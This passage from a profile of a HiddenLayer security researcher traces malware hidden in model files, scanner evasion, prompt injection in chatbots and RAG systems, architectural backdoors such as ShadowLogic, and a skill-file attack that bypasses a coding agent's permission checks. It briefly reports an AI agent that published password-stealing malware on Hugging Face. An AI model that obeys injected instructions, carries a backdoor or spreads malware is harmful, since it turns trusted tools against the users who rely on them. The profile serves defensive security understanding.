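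The immediate response was mostly publicity. Dark Reading quoted Janus at length and The CyberWire interviewed Bonner and Wickens, but neither included an outside expert's assessment. Several people asked the team whether criminals were already using the technique. The team answered on 20 December with HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022), an article about three malicious pickle files that had appeared in public repositories in January, July and November that year.

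HiddenLayer traced the addresses in these files to servers linked with other malware, including Cobalt Strike, much as the BlackBerry team had done with Beacon. This suggested that the files did not come from legitimate testing, but HiddenLayer acknowledged that it could not be certain anyone had used them in a real attack. The published instructions from the January and July files contain attack code but no model. They are good evidence that attackers used pickle, but weaker evidence that the attackers were targeting machine learning.

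A closer match, a PyTorch model with a payload hidden in its weights, appeared on VirusTotal on 4 February 2023. According to HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023), no anti-virus engine detected it. The model was probably a test, because the payload only displayed a message that the computer was compromised, and someone uploaded the file about half an hour after creating it. Its decoder read 24 of the 32 bits in each weight, as in EvilModel, so its maker may have followed that paper rather than HiddenLayer's code.

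### What has changed since

Malicious models are now a regular problem on Hugging Face. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that almost all of them used pickle, and cited research that found the rate of malicious uploads had grown fivefold in a year. The models' payloads stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Attackers have had little need to hide malware in the weights, since code in the pickle file can do the harm directly or download other malware to do it.

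Scanners catch some of these models, but most rely on lists of forbidden functions. Kellas and colleagues built two test models that got past two leading scanners. One used functions missing from the lists, and the other called forbidden functions indirectly. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes malicious models that the security company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face in February 2025. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. Their makers seem to have damaged the files on purpose, so that the malicious code ran before loading failed.

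In late 2022, shortly before HiddenLayer's post, PyTorch added a stricter, optional loading mode that accepts only a short list of functions needed to rebuild weights. It made this mode the default in version 2.6. *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's announcement of the new default, gives the example of a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the training of models, partly by putting malicious code in saved copies. The announcement does not mention HiddenLayer, so it is hard to say whether the ransomware experiment influenced the change.

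The new default would have stopped the 2022 attack as published, but it does not solve the problem completely. OSV's *PyTorch*, a security advisory, reported that an attacker could still run code in the safer mode, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* describes a later flaw that PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0. Some models also need functions that the mode blocks. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4 percent had at least one model that would not load in the safer mode. Some libraries turn the mode off so that such models will load, which leaves their users with the same risk as before.

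Safetensors avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Hugging Face released it in September 2022, before HiddenLayer published. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) followed 1,032 repositories that were older than the format and still active in 2024. More of them adopted safetensors over time, often through Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool, though most developers ignored the tool's offers to convert their models. The format moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

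In March 2025, 44.9 percent of the popular repositories that Kellas and colleagues surveyed still contained pickle models, although many of those also offered a Safetensors version. Safetensors stores a model's weights, so it cannot stop anyone from hiding data in them. It does prevent the payload from starting automatically, so an attacker needs another way to run it, as EvilModel did.

Attackers have since found other ways to hide malware in models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of 3.27 million repositories that found five malicious models in GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. Two of them contained a Windows program for controlling the victim's machine, stored after the weights in a part of the file that the loading software never reads. Hidden instructions made these models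 begin their answers with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user copied and ran it. The five models were downloaded 2,428 times in total, but a download does not necessarily mean a victim. The scan did not count malicious pickle files.

Other attackers put malware in the files that accompany a model rather than in its weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November an AI agent published a supposed language model whose settings made the user's computer run accompanying Python files if the user had allowed outside code. The malware stole passwords and keys, and the first it stole were the agent's own, when the agent tested the model. Five hours later the same account uploaded another model, which contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 repositories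 involved that day, and the researchers found no sign of real victims.

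## Publications, talks and public positions, 2023 to 2026

After the ransomware experiment, Janus's name appears more often on conference programmes than on articles. Her biography on the Enterprisers Project's site mentions "more than three dozen" publications, but her conference biography gave the same number two years later, so the figure is a poor measure of her recent output. The only article from this period that certainly has her byline is *Large language models*, a guide for IT managers that she wrote with Eoin Wickens for the Enterprisers Project in May 2023.

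Two months earlier, HiddenLayer had published a two-part article that covers much of the same material and ends with nearly the same words. The copies on the company's site have no byline. HiddenLayer's author page for Wickens lists both parts without a co-author, but it does the same for the ransomware post, which had three authors. Janus may have helped write the March article, or Wickens may have reused his own text.

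A June 2023 article on the abuse of cloud services appears on Wickens's HiddenLayer page and on Bonner's, *Tom Bonner*. HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub* lists the company's AI Threat Landscape reports without authors. Janus may have worked on any of these, but there is no good reason to credit her with them.

### Advice on language models

A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict which words are likely to follow others. Wickens and Janus described six risks of using one: malicious content, prompt injection, loss of privacy or breach of copyright, misinformation, harmful advice, and bias.

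Wickens and Janus were at their best on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes the model ignore its restrictions. If a chatbot can only produce text, the attacker gets forbidden text, but if it can also run code or use other services, the attacker may be able to control a computer. They advised companies to find out what their chatbot was connected to and whether it dealt with customers unsupervised.

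HiddenLayer's *The Dark Side of Large Language Models Part 1*, the first half of the March article, gives the example of MathGPT, an application that turned users' mathematics questions into Python code and ran it. A cleverly worded question could make the application run other code, much as a pickle file can.

Wickens and Janus called it "very problematic" to let a chatbot run code. Running code is now a main purpose of AI coding agents, so few companies will give it up to avoid the risk. The advice about checking a system's connections has held up better.

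The rest of the guide has less evidence behind it. To show how hard it is to trace the origin of training data, the two authors cited models with more than half a trillion parameters, but parameter count measures the size of the model, not of the data. They also simplified a case involving a mental health company, writing that it had let users unknowingly talk to a bot instead of a human volunteer. HiddenLayer's *The Dark Side of Large Language Models Part 2* (2023) names the company as Koko and describes the replies as partly or wholly written by AI.

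Wickens and Janus wrote that language models do not really "understand" what they produce and cannot tell fact from fiction. That was a more useful guide to what models can do in early 2023 than it is now, though people still need to check answers that matter. Their complaint that there was little or no regulation is also out of date. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires people to be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Wickens and Janus had asked for that, and also wanted talking to a bot to be a choice rather than the default.

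The guide contains no warning about malware in model files, although its authors had shown how to put ransomware in one five months earlier. HiddenLayer's March article did recommend checking models for malware and tampering.

### Malware habits in the team's other articles

The March article also described an experimental keylogger, a program that records what somebody types. The keylogger used ChatGPT to generate new malicious code each time it ran, so a scanner would have no fixed code to recognise. HiddenLayer concluded that security products should start scanning programs for harmful prompts and monitoring traffic to language model services, which is how an anti-virus company would respond to a new kind of evasion.

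HiddenLayer's *The Use and Abuse of AI Cloud Services* (2023) is even closer to the team's earlier work. Its main case was a set of 157 bots for the Iranian messaging app Rubika. A handful of users were running the bots on Hugging Face's hosting service for AI applications. Some of the bots could search private groups for specific words or send mass messages. Most of the bots' developers had hidden the code under layers of compression and encoding.

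The analysts traced a username and a web address in the code to IRATA, an Android application for stealing credit card details. They were confident that the person behind the username was running bots on Hugging Face, but could not confirm that the same person was behind IRATA. This was ordinary threat intelligence, connected to AI only because the bots were using an AI company's computers.

The article also warned that criminals would use AI hosting services to mine cryptocurrency, which they still do. SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* describes a case from June 2026 in which the security company Darktrace saw what looked like mining on a server that seemed to be a gateway to Amazon's AI models.

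### Models as software

Janus's talks give a better idea of her own interests. On 28 June 2024 she and Bonner gave *Malice in Chains* at OWASP Global AppSec, an application security conference in Lisbon. They set out to show that attackers can exploit machine learning files "in the same way as any other software", and that companies should handle them accordingly.

They went through the formats of four popular libraries, PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and scikit-learn, and described problems beyond pickle. Keras lets a developer use a custom Python function as a neural network layer, called a lambda layer, and can save that function in the model's HDF5 file. An attacker can therefore supply a function that does something unrelated to the model's task. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores the model's operations, and some TensorFlow operations can read and write files. In both cases, the attacker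 misuses a feature that works as designed, so the problem is hard to fix without breaking legitimate models. The talk ended with the ransomware attack from 2022.

Janus had been speaking about this subject for almost a year. *DEFCON 31*, AI Village's programme for its AI event at the DEF CON hacker conference, lists her as the speaker for *Not Just The Pickle*, a 55-minute survey of exploitable file formats, on 11 August 2023. She was also the only named presenter of *Malice in Chains* at CanSecWest (2024), which ran from 20 to 22 March. Of all the team's subjects, exploitable file formats are the most likely to be Janus's speciality.

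Janus was probably not the only person at HiddenLayer using the slogan. The company had published an article called *Models are Code*, on TensorFlow and Keras, by June 2023. Bonner's author page lists an article on Keras from 9 May that year, very likely the same one. Janus described models as "essentially code" ten months later.

In May 2024, Janus and Wickens spoke at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, about attacks on the AI supply chain (the models, data, libraries and hosting services that an AI system gets from other parties). Notes by Ayman Elsawah, who was in the audience, appear in Last Week As A vCISO's *BSides Day 2 Summary* (2024). Elsawah's main impression was that AI security was "like taking software security back to 2000", with people having to learn again to check signatures and scan files. The notes give mostly the same advice Janus had given Dark Reading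 after the ransomware experiment, but add that models should be monitored constantly and that people should not have direct access to them.

Scanning has become more common since Janus's 2024 talks, though it still has gaps. The case for signing has become stronger, because an intruder broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had replaced the affected credentials and tightened controls on its computing clusters, and it advised users to replace their own access tokens. Even if the intruder altered no models, users need a way to check that a file is still the one its author uploaded.

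### Attacks on a model's behaviour

Janus and Wickens also gave an introductory talk on adversarial machine learning, *Sleeping With One AI Open*, at BSidesSF in 2023 and at 44CON, a security conference in London. Class Central's summary of the 44CON version describes a 56-minute talk that explained the basics of machine learning and went through each type of attack, with examples, consequences and defences. According to the summary, human health and life could be at risk because medical equipment and critical infrastructure also use machine learning.

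In 2025 Janus returned to CanSecWest alone and distinguished the attacks she had described the year before from a newer kind. In *AI Security Landscape*, she gave the example of ShadowLogic, an architectural backdoor. The attacker changes the sequence of calculations the model performs, whereas a conventional backdoor is in the weights. Janus called this "quite a different beast" from a hijacked file, because the attacker controls the model's answers rather than the computer.

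The scanners that caught the 2022 attack looked for suspicious Python functions, but this kind of backdoor does not need any. It consists of calculations, like the rest of the model, so an analyst has to work out what those calculations are for. Malware analysts would find this problem familiar, since the 2014 talk on evasion was also about programs with nothing obviously wrong with them. But to solve it they have to know what a normal model looks like inside, which they would not learn from reading machine instructions.

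Janus also covered prompt injection through images and sound, attacks on the graphics processors that run AI, and the growing number of flaws in machine learning tools. She argued that in the previous twelve months attackers had moved from experiments to real exploitation "across the entire AI stack". The best evidence in the abstract is a Microsoft lawsuit against people who sold illicit access to its AI service, which shows that a criminal market existed. The abstract has no figures for the other trends, and one lawsuit is weak support for the word "entire". Such attacks on AI companies and their customers have continued since.

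On 27 April 2025 Janus and Wickens spoke at BSidesSF for the third year running, this time on what to do after an attack. Conference Intel's *When AI Goes Awry* names the two speakers. According to BSidesSF's *When AI Goes Awry* (2025), they examined a case involving a language model with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers.

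RAG makes an investigation harder. If an attacker has put instructions in one of the documents, the user's question and the model's answer may not be enough to explain what happened. Investigators also need to know which documents the system retrieved and what they contained at the time, which many systems do not record. Janus and Wickens identified poor logging, poor visibility and unclear accountability as the main difficulties, and proposed ways to prioritize incidents.

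SC Media and the Enterprisers Project biography both mention a talk by Janus at SEC-T, a Swedish security conference, but give no date or subject. A later biography in the conference database InfoconDB omits it and lists CanSecWest, BSidesSF, DEF CON and 44CON alongside Recon. The SEC-T talk may well date from Janus's years in malware analysis.

### Who should check a model

Janus has never set out a full position on who is responsible for AI security, but her advice assigns tasks to most of the parties. She advises companies that download models to scan them and developers to sign them. In the 2023 guide, Wickens and Janus said that providers of language models must also examine their training data for imbalances, check periodically that predictions are still accurate and fair, and tell users how far a service relies on AI. They wanted governments to regulate the technology "swiftly".

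With a list like this, each party can assume that another has done the checking. PyTorch's maintainers had left the checking to users, while Janus thought that businesses were often unaware of any risk. By 2025 she was putting more of the burden on the people who build AI systems, and called for "proactive security-by-design" instead of repairs after each attack. This is probably the more realistic policy, because PyTorch's safer default protects people who have never heard of pickle, which advice to users would not do.

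Janus told SC Media that warning people about threats to AI and sharing her knowledge at conferences was one of the more rewarding parts of the job. Her belief in raising awareness makes sense, since a company will not scan a model it considers harmless data.

According to the profile, when Janus left malware work she had to learn how AI can deliver "traditional malware payloads". That description fits her talks on file formats but is too narrow for the 2025 talk, in which the most worrying attack had no traditional payload.

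Women make up about 20 to 25 percent of the cybersecurity workforce. Janus also told SC Media that bringing in more would take equal pay, better opportunities for growth and an end to toxic workplace cultures. She has made no known public statement on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or catastrophic risk from AI.

### HiddenLayer's turn to agents

In September 2026 Janus was still at HiddenLayer as a principal security researcher, one of ten people listed on the company's research page. Wickens, by then director of threat intelligence, and Jim Simpson, who both wrote the Cobalt Strike book with her, were also listed. Bonner, who had been vice president of research in 2024, was not.

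The team has shifted its research from models to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Most recent titles in HiddenLayer's *Research* concern agents that write code. One article describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through "skills", packages of instructions that users add to extend what an agent can do. An attacker can bypass the agent's permission checks by putting harmful settings at the top of a skill file.

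People share skills much as they share models, and HiddenLayer treats both as supply chain risks. A malicious skill also resembles a malicious pickle file, because the user adds seemingly harmless content that makes a trusted program act for the attacker. The company's index lists these articles without author names, so it is unclear whether Janus has worked on agents herself.

HiddenLayer is due to help secure AI in the American nuclear energy sector under Prometheus, a $60 million Department of Energy initiative. The company plans to use part of its $100 million September funding round to protect AI agents while they run. A scanner can check a model or skill before anyone uses it, but an agent may also encounter hostile instructions in a web page or document during a task, and the only chance to stop it then is to monitor what it does.
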